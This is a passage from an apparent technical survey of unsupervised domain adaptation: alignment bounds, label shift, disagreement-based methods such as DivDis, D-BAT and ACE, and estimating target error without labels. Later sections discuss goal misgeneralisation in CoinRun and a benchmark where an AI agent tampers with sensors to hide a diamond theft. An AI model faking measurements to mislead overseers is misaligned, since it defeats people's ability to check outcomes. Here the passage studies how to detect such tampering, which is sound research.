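where $z$ is the list of features and $\phi$ the mapping. For example, suppose a feature takes the values −2 and 2 in the source and −1 and 1 in the target. Both averages are 0, so comparing only the averages shows no difference. The variances are 4 and 1, so CORAL gives $(4-1)^2 = 9$. A mapping that includes the square of the feature would also detect the difference.

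Small batches give noisy estimates of how much the source and target data differ. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution at both hospitals, the averages of two batches of 8 scans have an expected squared difference of 0.25, although the true difference is zero. Training then adjusts the features to reduce a difference that doesn't exist. Napoli and White cite several studies in which alignment did worse than no alignment. Napoli and White's method sorts each dataset into as many clusters as a batch has examples, then builds each batch by drawing one example from each cluster. This made the estimates more accurate and improved target accuracy on four benchmarks.

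*Optimal transport* finds the way to move one distribution onto the other that minimises the average distance moved. Suppose source features lie at 0 and 10 and target features at 2 and 12. Moving 0 to 2 and 10 to 12 gives an average distance of 2, while the other pairing gives 10. The smaller average is the Wasserstein distance, which a network can be trained to reduce. Source points can also keep their labels when they are moved, so the target point at 2 gets the label of the source point at 0. That label is correct only if the nearest group in the other hospital contains the same kind of tissue. The bounds that Redko and colleagues list for the maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance also include a term that cannot be estimated from unlabelled data.

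### Heads that disagree on purpose

A domain head reacts to any difference between source and target, including differences that have no effect on the predicted class. Another group of methods looks only for differences that would change a label. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) does this with two label heads on one feature extractor. As *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) explains, training alternates between two steps:

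1. Keep the extractor fixed. Train both heads to classify the source correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on target inputs.
2. Keep the heads fixed. Train the extractor to preserve source accuracy while making the heads agree on target inputs.

Disagreement is the average absolute difference between the two heads' class probabilities. If one head gives a scan a 90% chance of tumour and the other gives it 30%, the difference is 0.6 for each of the two classes, so the disagreement is 0.6.

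Two heads that both fit the source data can't disagree much on inputs close to source examples. Strong disagreement therefore identifies target inputs whose class the source labels don't determine, and the second step moves the features of those inputs to where the heads agree. But this step can move a tumour's features into the "normal" region just as well as into the "tumour" region, because the heads agree in both.

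Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, start from the classifier $h$ that the developer will actually use and search for a single rival:

$$d_h = \max_{h'}\big[D_T(h',h) - D_S(h',h)\big], \qquad R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d_h + \lambda.$$

The proof only needs to limit the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$, and $h^*$ is one of the possible rivals to $h$, so it is enough to consider the worst rival instead of the worst pair of rules. Suppose the worst rival disagrees with $h$ on 2% of source scans and 14% of target scans, while the worst pair, which doesn't include $h$, disagrees on 5% and 45%. With source and joint errors of 5% each, the bound is 22% using the worst rival and 50% using the worst pair. Searching for one rule is also easier than searching for two.

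The *margin disparity discrepancy* extends this to classifiers that produce scores. It counts partial disagreement when the rival chooses the same label by a narrow margin. If the required margin is 2 and the rival's margin is 0.5, the disagreement is 0.75 instead of 0. Researchers also search for rivals to bound the error of a trained model.

These measures can still be too large to be useful, because a sufficiently flexible network can agree with $h$ on every source example and disagree with it on every target example, whatever the true labels are. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that both kinds of divergence become meaningless when the class of rules is too large, which is common with deep networks.

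### Perfect alignment with complete target error

Training can lower the source error and the divergence, but changing the features also changes $\lambda$. An extractor that gives every scan the same features aligns the hospitals perfectly but makes diagnosis impossible. The source loss prevents that extreme case, because the classifier would also fail on the source. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source loss does not prevent alignment from making the classifier fail on the target.

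In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A single rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either set, so $\lambda = 0$. The extractor then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, which spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows an alternative that maps each target input $x$ to $2-x$.

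| Input | True label | Feature in Zhao and colleagues' example | Feature if the target is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Source, −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Target, 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Target, 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In this example, source and target inputs with the same feature have opposite labels. A classifier that predicts 1 when the feature is above 0.5 has no source error but gets every target input wrong. Any rule that labels a source input correctly mislabels the target input with the same feature, so the two error rates always add up to 100% and $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1. With the extractor that reverses the target, the same classifier makes no errors. Both extractors reach zero source error and zero divergence, so the training objective has the same value for both. As in the impossibility theorems, choosing between them would require target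 labels or a further assumption.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound whose last term is the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, measured on the features. This term is zero whenever covariate shift holds for the features, but covariate shift in the original inputs does not guarantee that. In the example, covariate shift holds for the inputs because source and target do not overlap, yet the term is 1.

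*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that discarding information can also cause hidden errors. Suppose half the scans at each hospital show tumours and half carry a scanner mark. At the source hospital, the mark appears on exactly the tumour scans, while at the new one it is unrelated to the diagnosis. Cell size reveals tumours at both hospitals, but all cells look larger at the new one. If the extractor keeps only the mark, the features align perfectly and the classifier has no source error, but its target error is 50%. The alignment term favours the mark over cell size because the mark is equally common at both hospitals.

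Researchers still use the bound to design new methods. In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) minimise a classification loss and a domain-adversarial loss. They argue that reducing two terms of their bound ensures a good representation, but this holds only if the third term, a joint error that depends on the features, stays small. In their comparison, an earlier video model trained with only these two losses improved on source-only training by just 1.58%, which suggests that the losses are not enough by themselves. Their method gets better results with a different architecture, which subtracts a video's static content, such as its background, from the representation of movement.

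### When the label frequencies differ

If source and target features have the same distribution, any classifier that uses them must predict each label equally often in both. This causes errors whenever the true label frequencies differ. Suppose 50% of source scans and 10% of target scans show tumours, and the classifier flags a share $q$ of the scans in each set. Its source error is at least $|q - 50\%|$ and its target error is at least $|q - 10\%|$, so the two errors add up to at least 40 percentage points.

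| Share flagged at both hospitals | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 0% |

Training on source labels pushes the classifier towards the first row. It then flags 50 of every 100 target scans, although only 10 show tumours, so at least 40 of the flags are wrong. If imperfect alignment lets the flagged shares of source and target scans differ by 15 points, the minimum total error drops to 25.

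Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind:

$$R_S + R_T \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2,$$

provided the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. For the hospitals above, with perfect alignment, the formula gives a minimum of only about 7 points, so the direct count is much more informative. The formula also gives zero for the example with complete target error, where the labels are equally common in source and target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) nevertheless calls the combination of invariant features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

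Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the differences in label frequency caused the decline, because the extractor could also have matched some digits with the wrong ones.

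### Aligning the right examples

One remedy is to reweight the source by label before aligning it, as in the correction for label shift. In the hospital example, the weighted source would contain 10% tumours, and matching its features to the target would no longer force any errors. This works when the features of examples with each label have the same distribution in source and target, a condition called *generalized label shift*.

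The developer must first estimate the label frequencies in the target. Black-box shift estimation can do this if the classifier's error rates for each label are the same in source and target, but those rates may differ until alignment has succeeded. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumours and 10% of normal scans in the source, but 60% and 30% in the target. If 10% of target scans contain tumours, the classifier flags 33% of all target scans, and the method estimates the prevalence as 29%. After exact alignment, a classifier that is perfect on the source reweighted to this estimate would flag 29% of target scans, so its target error would be at least 19%.

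Class-conditional methods instead try to match tumours with tumours and normal scans with normal scans. *DART* (2018) gives the domain head a combination of each scan's features and label. For example, features (2, 3) become (2, 3, 0, 0) for a tumour and (0, 0, 2, 3) for a normal scan, so the domain head compares the classes separately. Only the source has true labels, so the method uses predicted labels for the target.

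This check can pass even when the target predictions are wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the classifier predicts 1 for every feature above 0.5 in both source and target, so the combinations of features and predicted labels match perfectly even though every target prediction is wrong.

### Adapting without alignment

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Connect, Not Collapse* that a network can adapt well even when its source and target features are easy to tell apart. They first trained the network on source and target images together using *contrastive pretraining*, which needs no labels. This method makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both versions similar features and different images different features. They then fine-tuned the network on the labelled source images.

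Contrastive learning matched or beat strong domain-adversarial and self-training methods on four image benchmarks. On DomainNet, one of the four, a classifier predicted which domain an image came from with an error of about 8% using contrastive features, compared with 14% using domain-adversarial features. The contrastive features separated domains about as clearly as classes.

In a small example from the paper, the source contains sketches of a clock and a butterfly, and the target contains photographs of both. Suppose an alteration is most likely to preserve both the object and the style, and least likely to change both. The network then represents style and object along separate directions, apart from a constant. The table shows these directions and a third that mixes the two, with signs in place of exact values.

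| Image | Style | Object | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | + | + | + |
| Butterfly sketch | + | − | − |
| Clock photograph | − | + | − |
| Butterfly photograph | − | − | + |

A classifier trained on the sketches cannot use style, which is the same for both sketches, so it learns that a positive object feature means "clock". This rule is also correct for the photographs. If alterations turned clock sketches into butterfly photographs more often than into clock photographs, the network would favour the mixed direction over the object direction. The classifier would still label the sketches correctly but would get both photographs wrong.

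The method therefore relies on an assumption about the alterations instead of on alignment. Shen and colleagues estimated how easily alterations connect classes and domains, and found that this assumption held on average in DomainNet and another benchmark. Ratios of these estimates explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy across DomainNet's transfers. Accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower when they removed images to weaken the useful connections than when they removed the same number at random. Their estimates used target labels, so a developer without those labels could not run the same check.

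*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines contrastive pretraining with a domain-adversarial loss, then freezes the features and trains a classifier on source labels. Its theory shows how the error falls with more data, but it assumes that the aligned features relate to the label in the same way in source and target. This assumption rules out the failures that Zhao and colleagues describe.

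The experiments include networks trained from scratch on Office-31, a set of product pictures from Amazon and photographs from two cameras, and on Office-Home, which has more varied images. The table gives average accuracies for the networks that use the ResNet architecture.

| Transfers | Source-only | Domain-adversarial | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, between the two cameras (2) | 30.1% | 65.5% | 48.0% |
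| Office-31, to or from Amazon pictures (4) | 7.9% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Office-Home (6) | 9.7% | 9.3% | 7.4% |

Alignment helped most between the two cameras, where the shift is relatively small. On Office-Home, domain-adversarial training was slightly less accurate on average than source-only training, and adding contrastive learning lowered accuracy further. With a vision transformer, the combined method beat source-only training in five of the six Office-Home transfers and raised average accuracy from 8.1% to 9.2%. Most of these accuracies are very low because the networks started from random parameters, so they are weak evidence of how alignment would affect a network that already has good features.

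## Can unlabelled data separate rules that fit the source labels equally well?

In the earlier scanner-mark example, the mark appeared on every tumour scan at the source hospital and on no others, so a classifier could fit every source label by looking for abnormal cells or by looking for the mark. Only looking for abnormal cells still works at the new hospital. When two features always agree in the source data, as they do here, they have a *complete spurious correlation*. The labels don't show which feature the developer wants the classifier to use, and more source data of the same kind would not help.

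Neural networks tend to learn the simpler feature, which here is probably the mark. Lowering a single classifier's predicted risk may only make it more confident in predictions based on the mark. Self-training can sometimes remove a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature, as the coloured-digit experiment showed, but only if that reliance is not too strong at the start.

### A game agent that runs past the coin

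The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

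Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about it because the reward was correct throughout training, so a better reward would not have prevented the failure. They also worry because an agent that keeps its abilities can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas one that loses them can only cause accidents.

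Training examples that break the correlation can greatly reduce the problem, as they did in CoinRun when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the agents received rewards on these examples, and a developer whose labelled data has a complete correlation has no such labelled examples. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), even unlimited data may not identify the right features if the training settings do not vary the spurious feature in distinguishable ways.

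*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even a model trained on perfectly accurate labels might learn either to give correct answers or to give the answers a human would give. These two rules differ only on inputs where the human would be wrong.

### Training two heads and choosing one

Unlabelled target data can help if it contains inputs on which the rules conflict, such as a scan with a mark and normal cells. The developer trains two label heads, usually on a shared feature extractor. Both must fit the source labels, and an extra term rewards them for giving different answers on the target:

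$$L_S(h_1) + L_S(h_2) + \alpha\,A_T(h_1,h_2),$$

where $L_S$ is the source loss and $A_T$ is low when the heads differ in the desired way. Maximum classifier discrepancy, described earlier, also trains two heads to disagree, but then changes the features until they agree again. Here the heads stay different, and the developer chooses between them.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the example of a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head might learn to recognise the animal and the other the background, and the label of a single cow in the desert would show which head recognises the animal. Their method, DivDis, ranks target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few (16 by default), and DivDis keeps the head that predicts those labels more accurately. A person can sometimes choose the head without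 any target labels, by checking which part of a source image each head relies on.

The experiment used a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, in which every source waterbird appears against water and every landbird against land. With a few labels used to choose between its heads, DivDis reached 82.4% *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Choosing in the same way between two independently trained networks gave 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule and neither was a good choice.

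### Three ways to reward disagreement

The methods differ in their assumed *conflict rate*, the share of target inputs to which the two rules give different labels.

**DivDis** makes the heads' answers statistically independent. It minimises their mutual information,

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often head 1 answers $a$ and head 2 answers $b$. This is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximal disagreement because a head that always reversed the other's answer would disagree completely while using the same feature. If a share $q_1$ of target scans contain tumours and a share $q_2$ carry the mark, independence implies a conflict rate of $q_1(1-q_2)+(1-q_1)q_2$. That is 50% when both shares are 50%, and 18% when both are 10%. An optional term keeps each head's average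 prediction close to a chosen label distribution.

**D-BAT** (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) makes the heads disagree on every target input. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, minimise the average of

$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the heads' probabilities of tumour. They train one network normally and then a second against it, because training both at once was unstable. Their argument resembles the bounds in the previous section. If the true rule fits the source perfectly, the first network's target error can't exceed its largest possible disagreement with a rule that fits the source, and the second network searches for that rule.

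**ACE** (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) makes the heads disagree confidently, but only on the inputs where they already differ most. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define *concept extrapolation* as reproducing an intended concept on the target using only source labels and unlabelled target inputs. The developer sets a lower bound on the conflict rate, which fixes how many inputs the loss selects. With two heads, the target loss is

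$$\frac1k\sum_{i\in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1-\log(1-p_2)\big] + \frac1k\sum_{i\in T_{01}}\big[-\log(1-p_1)-\log p_2\big].$$

The set $T_{10}$ contains the $k$ inputs most likely to get "tumour" from head 1 and "normal" from head 2, and $T_{01}$ contains the $k$ most likely to get the reverse.

### Ten scans through the ACE loss

In the batch below, the cells and the mark conflict on scans 7 to 10. Early in training, head 1 relies slightly more on the mark and head 2 slightly more on the cells. The last two columns give the products of the heads' probabilities, so for scan 7 the chance of "tumour, normal" is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%.

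| Scan | Cells | Mark | Head 1: chance of tumour | Head 2: chance of tumour | "Tumour, normal" | "Normal, tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Tumour | Yes | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 4–6 | Normal | No | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 7 | Normal | Yes | 70% | 40% | **42%** | 12% |
| 8 | Normal | Yes | 80% | 60% | **32%** | 12% |
| 9 | Tumour | No | 30% | 50% | 15% | **35%** |
| 10 | Tumour | No | 40% | 60% | 16% | **36%** |

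With a lower bound of 0.4, the loss selects four of the ten scans, two for each kind of conflict. These are scans 7 and 8 for "tumour, normal" and scans 9 and 10 for "normal, tumour". The loss is

$$\tfrac12(-\ln 0.42-\ln 0.32)+\tfrac12(-\ln 0.35-\ln 0.36)\approx 1.00+1.04=2.04.$$

If each score could move separately, one gradient step of size 1 would raise head 1's chance of tumour on scan 7 from 70% to 73% and lower head 2's from 40% to 35%. On scan 8, both heads answer "tumour". The same step would lower head 2's chance from 60% to 53%, and a second step would take it below 50%. Scans 1 to 6 contribute nothing, so this loss does not push the heads apart where the two rules agree, whereas D-BAT would push them apart on all ten scans.

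The selection depends entirely on how the heads happen to differ at the start. If they had differed over image brightness instead of cells and marks, the same steps would have strengthened that difference.

### When the conflict rate is wrong

Suppose training has succeeded, so that head 1 follows the mark and head 2 follows the cells, each with 99% confidence. Tumours and marks each appear on half the target scans. The table gives the target loss for these heads at different conflict rates. The lowest possible value of each loss is zero, and values can be compared only within a row.

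| Loss | 10% conflict | 50% conflict | 100% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| D-BAT | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Where the correct rules have a high loss, training can lower it by moving the heads away from them. Daniels and colleagues prove that a correct pair of heads reaches the lowest possible loss under ACE exactly when the bounds for both kinds of conflict are no higher than the true rates. Under DivDis, a correct pair reaches the minimum only when the conflict rate is the one that independence implies, and under D-BAT only when it is 100%. However, other pairs may reach the same minimum under ACE. For example, when the true conflict rate is 100%, heads that differ on only a tenth of the scans also satisfy a bound of 0.1.

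An earlier independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), found the same sensitivity in DivDis and D-BAT. It used images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. D-BAT did best when the digit and the vehicle always indicated different labels in the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when they were unrelated. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data departed from these conditions. Tuning the strength of the disagreement term or adding more heads did not recover the lost accuracy.

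Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement between heads guarantees little about their accuracy. If four target scans all show tumours, and 1 means "tumour" and 0 means "normal", seven heads could label them 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Any two of these heads disagree on at least two scans, yet none gets more than two right. The method therefore depends on the network's tendency to learn some rules before others. In one experiment, they kept the labelled data fixed and changed only which rules conflicted in the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a simple network and 56.7% using a ResNet, a common image network. With the other set, it reached 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using the ResNet.

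### The 2025 experiments

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with complete correlations: points on a plane, two sets of joined images, bird photographs, celebrity portraits and pairs of sentences. They set the target conflict rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and measured how well the two heads matched the two rules. ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 did best at a conflict rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at rates of 0.5 and above but poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory predicts.

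Another experiment used the original Waterbirds data, where a few source waterbirds appear on land and a few landbirds on water, so background correlates strongly but not perfectly with bird type. Both heads trained on the same bird labels.

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Accuracy of the other head on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 70.9 ± 2.3% | 90.7 ± 1.1% |
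| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 67.7 ± 8.1% | 72.9 ± 1.3% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 53.9 ± 12.8% | 74.0 ± 3.6% |
| Source-only training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% | 63.1 ± 2.9% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 33.1 ± 23.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the spread of the DivDis results. ACE has a clearer advantage in its other head, which learned the background much better. The choice of lower bound mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis, since a bound of 0.1 lowered ACE's accuracy by 17 points. The D-BAT result probably depends on the setup, because Pagliardini and colleagues, who developed D-BAT, reported 88.7% average accuracy for it on Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to match the heads to the rules, so a developer would need at least a few target labels to choose the right head.

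### Detecting tampered measurements

Sometimes the developer knows enough about the two rules to choose a head without target labels. Suppose an AI agent guards a diamond in a vault, and several sensors report whether the diamond is still there. On trusted data the sensors are always right, so "the diamond is there" and "all the sensors report that it is there" fit the labels equally well. On untrusted data the agent may have tampered with the sensors to hide a theft. The developer wants a classifier that detects the diamond, but training may produce one that detects what the sensors report.

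Tampering makes bad outcomes look good, and in this benchmark the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. Every conflict is therefore a case where the outcome looks good but is bad. Daniels and colleagues kept only the half of the ACE loss for that direction of disagreement. This also determines which head to use, because the correct one outputs "no" wherever the two disagree.

The experiments used two small language models, of 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and two datasets. The score was the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a faked one, so guessing gives 50%. The best existing method learns from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other, and scored 98.5% on a dataset called Diamond in a Vault. ACE came within a percentage point of that, although it treated the untrusted data as unlabelled and ignored its measurements.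 On the other dataset, Generated Stories, ACE clearly beat DivDis and the simple baselines but not the best method, which scored 96.1%. Because ACE doesn't need contradictory measurements, it could be useful against an agent that always tampers with every sensor.

### Returning to the coin

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied ACE to the game. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the one that showed the agent reaching the coin. The agent then trained on its own estimate of that reward.

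The agent that pursued a hypothesis chosen by a person collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right. A version that pursued both hypotheses reached 65.4%. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the improvement, since the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The person's choice also worked only because one of the two hypotheses was right.

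### Limits and later work

A developer has to guess the conflict rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with several lower bounds on it and keeping the highest one that does not sharply raise the loss on held-out data. In the ten-scan example, raising the bound from 0.4 to 0.8 would increase the loss of the ideal pair from 0.04 to 4.6, because the loss would have to include scans on which the rules agree. The rise in loss was a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on realistic images. Daniels and colleagues chose the cut-off for a "sharp" rise using the true conflict rates and test accuracy, which a developer would not have.

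The heads can also disagree over something irrelevant. One head could follow the mark on every scan, while the other follows it on scans with the familiar stain and reverses its answer on scans with the new hospital's stain. Both fit the source perfectly and disagree on the whole target, which minimises D-BAT's loss, yet neither detects tumours. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling source from target is easier than learning a different feature. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ACE and suggest penalising differences between source and target features, which would bring in the alignment problems described in the previous section.

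ACE's developers have a commercial interest in it. Two of the 2025 paper's authors work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and the paper describes the method as patent pending. The 2023 CoinRun paper called the algorithm proprietary and did not describe its loss. The 2025 paper gives the loss in full, so outsiders can test the method, and it reports where other methods did better. No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

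Later work studies disagreement more generally. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that two losses used to maximise disagreement may not do so even when minimised perfectly, and proposes a replacement that could also be used in methods like D-BAT. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses disagreeing heads to recognise unfamiliar satellite images. With everything else held fixed, the disagreement term improved detection scores by about 0.5 to 2 percentage points. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that overcame the preference for simple features on joined digit and vehicle images but was ineffective on harder tasks. Losses that directly rewarded diversity did not appear to help language models, despite many variations.

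## Does a predicted risk stay accurate after training has minimised it?

Most of the methods described so far train a classifier, or choose between several, using a score that needs no target labels. Such a score can be accurate for a classifier trained without it but far too low for the classifier that minimises it, because minimising the score favours classifiers whose errors it underestimates.

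### A hundred equally good candidates

Suppose 100 candidate classifiers each err on 20% of target scans. The developer's estimates of their error rates scatter independently around 20% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about the noise in an error rate measured on 400 examples. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve falls about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The candidate with the lowest estimate therefore has a predicted error of about 15% and a true error of 20%. With 10,000 candidates, the lowest estimate would be about 12%.

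If the scatter comes from the particular scans in the sample, the developer can remove the problem by estimating the winner's error again on new unlabelled scans, which gives the true 20% on average. New scans do not remove a bias, so if the method underestimates every candidate's error by 6 points, the new estimate averages 14%.

A bias that is the same for every candidate does not change their ranking. Often the bias differs between candidates, because the method suits some classifiers better than others. If the 2-point scatter came from such differences instead of sampling noise, the method would predict the same 15% error for the winner on any number of new scans.

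Training searches far more than 100 candidates, and each gradient step moves towards a lower estimate whether or not the true error falls. In the earlier example of 100 scans, making the classifier more confident lowered the predicted error without changing any answers. Whether an estimator stays accurate after training therefore depends on whether training can lower the estimate more easily than it can lower the true error.

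### Importance-weighted validation

A developer can score each candidate classifier by its importance-weighted error on held-out source data. Under covariate shift with correct weights, this is an unbiased estimate of target error, but a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it and make it noisy. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced *deep embedded validation*, which makes two changes to reduce this noise.

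They first compute the weights from each candidate's own features instead of the raw inputs. Adaptation usually makes source and target features more alike, so the weights are less extreme. They then use the fact that correct weights average 1. With weights $w_i$ and losses $\ell_i$ on $n$ held-out source examples, the estimate is

$$\hat R_T = \frac1n\sum_i\big[w_i\ell_i + \eta\,(w_i-1)\big], \qquad \eta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

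Suppose a classifier's loss is 0.2 on every example, but the weights in the sample happen to average 1.2. The plain weighted loss is 0.24. Here $\eta$ is −0.2, so the correction subtracts 0.04 and recovers 0.2.

You et al. tested how well this score works for choosing training settings. On VisDA, where the source images are computer-generated and the target images are photographs, they tuned maximum classifier discrepancy, the method with two disagreeing heads. On Office-31, they tuned a domain-adversarial network. The table gives the target accuracy of the chosen models.

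| Score used to choose the model | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Importance-weighted error, using pretrained features | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| Deep embedded validation | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Error on labelled target data | 72.6% | 88.2% |

Choosing by this score worked almost as well as choosing with target labels, but these figures measure the quality of the choice, not the accuracy of the estimated risk. The score also requires covariate shift to hold for the features, and aligning the features can break that condition. In Zhao and colleagues' example of perfect alignment, every weight is 1 and the source error is zero, so deep embedded validation would predict a target error of 0% when the true error is 100%. Domain-adversarial training lowers the source error and aligns the features, and both changes lower the estimate.

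### Counting predictions below a confidence threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. The predicted target error is the share of target inputs below the same threshold. If a classifier errs on 10% of held-out source scans, and 10% of all held-out source scans have a confidence below 80%, the threshold is 80%. If 25% of target scans then fall below 80%, the predicted error is 25%.

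Garg and colleagues' method needs only the threshold to carry over from source to target, even if the model's stated probabilities are wrong. They tested it by keeping each model fixed and varying the target, using corrupted images, reproduced datasets, new subpopulations and shifts from real applications. Its predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that any method without target labels, including theirs, must fail on some shifts.

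Entropy minimisation can lower the predicted error by raising confidences above the threshold. In the example of 100 scans, 20 have a confidence of 60% and the rest 95%. With a threshold of 80%, those 20 scans fall below it, so the predicted error is 20%, close to the true 18%. After training raises all the confidences to 95%, no scan falls below the threshold and the predicted error is zero. Resetting the threshold on source data would not help if the source contains no scans like those 20.

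### Agreement between networks

Error can also be estimated by training the same network twice. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the share of unlabelled test inputs on which two such runs disagree is close to their error rate. They traced this to the calibration of all possible runs taken together. For example, if 80% of runs call each scan in a group a tumour, and 80% of those scans are tumours, then two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and a single run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

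If only 60% of those scans were tumours, the error would rise to 44% while the disagreement stayed at 32%. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) showed that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels.

The method in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) does not require calibration, but it uses many networks. On many shifts, plotting networks' target accuracies against their source accuracies gives a straight line, once both axes are rescaled to stretch the regions near 0% and 100%. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, plotting the target agreement rates of pairs of networks against their source agreement rates gives nearly the same line. A developer can fit the agreement line without target labels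 and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

For one set of images with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239, compared with 0.834 and −0.228 for the accuracy line. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives a target accuracy of 88.3% and the accuracy line gives 87.4%.

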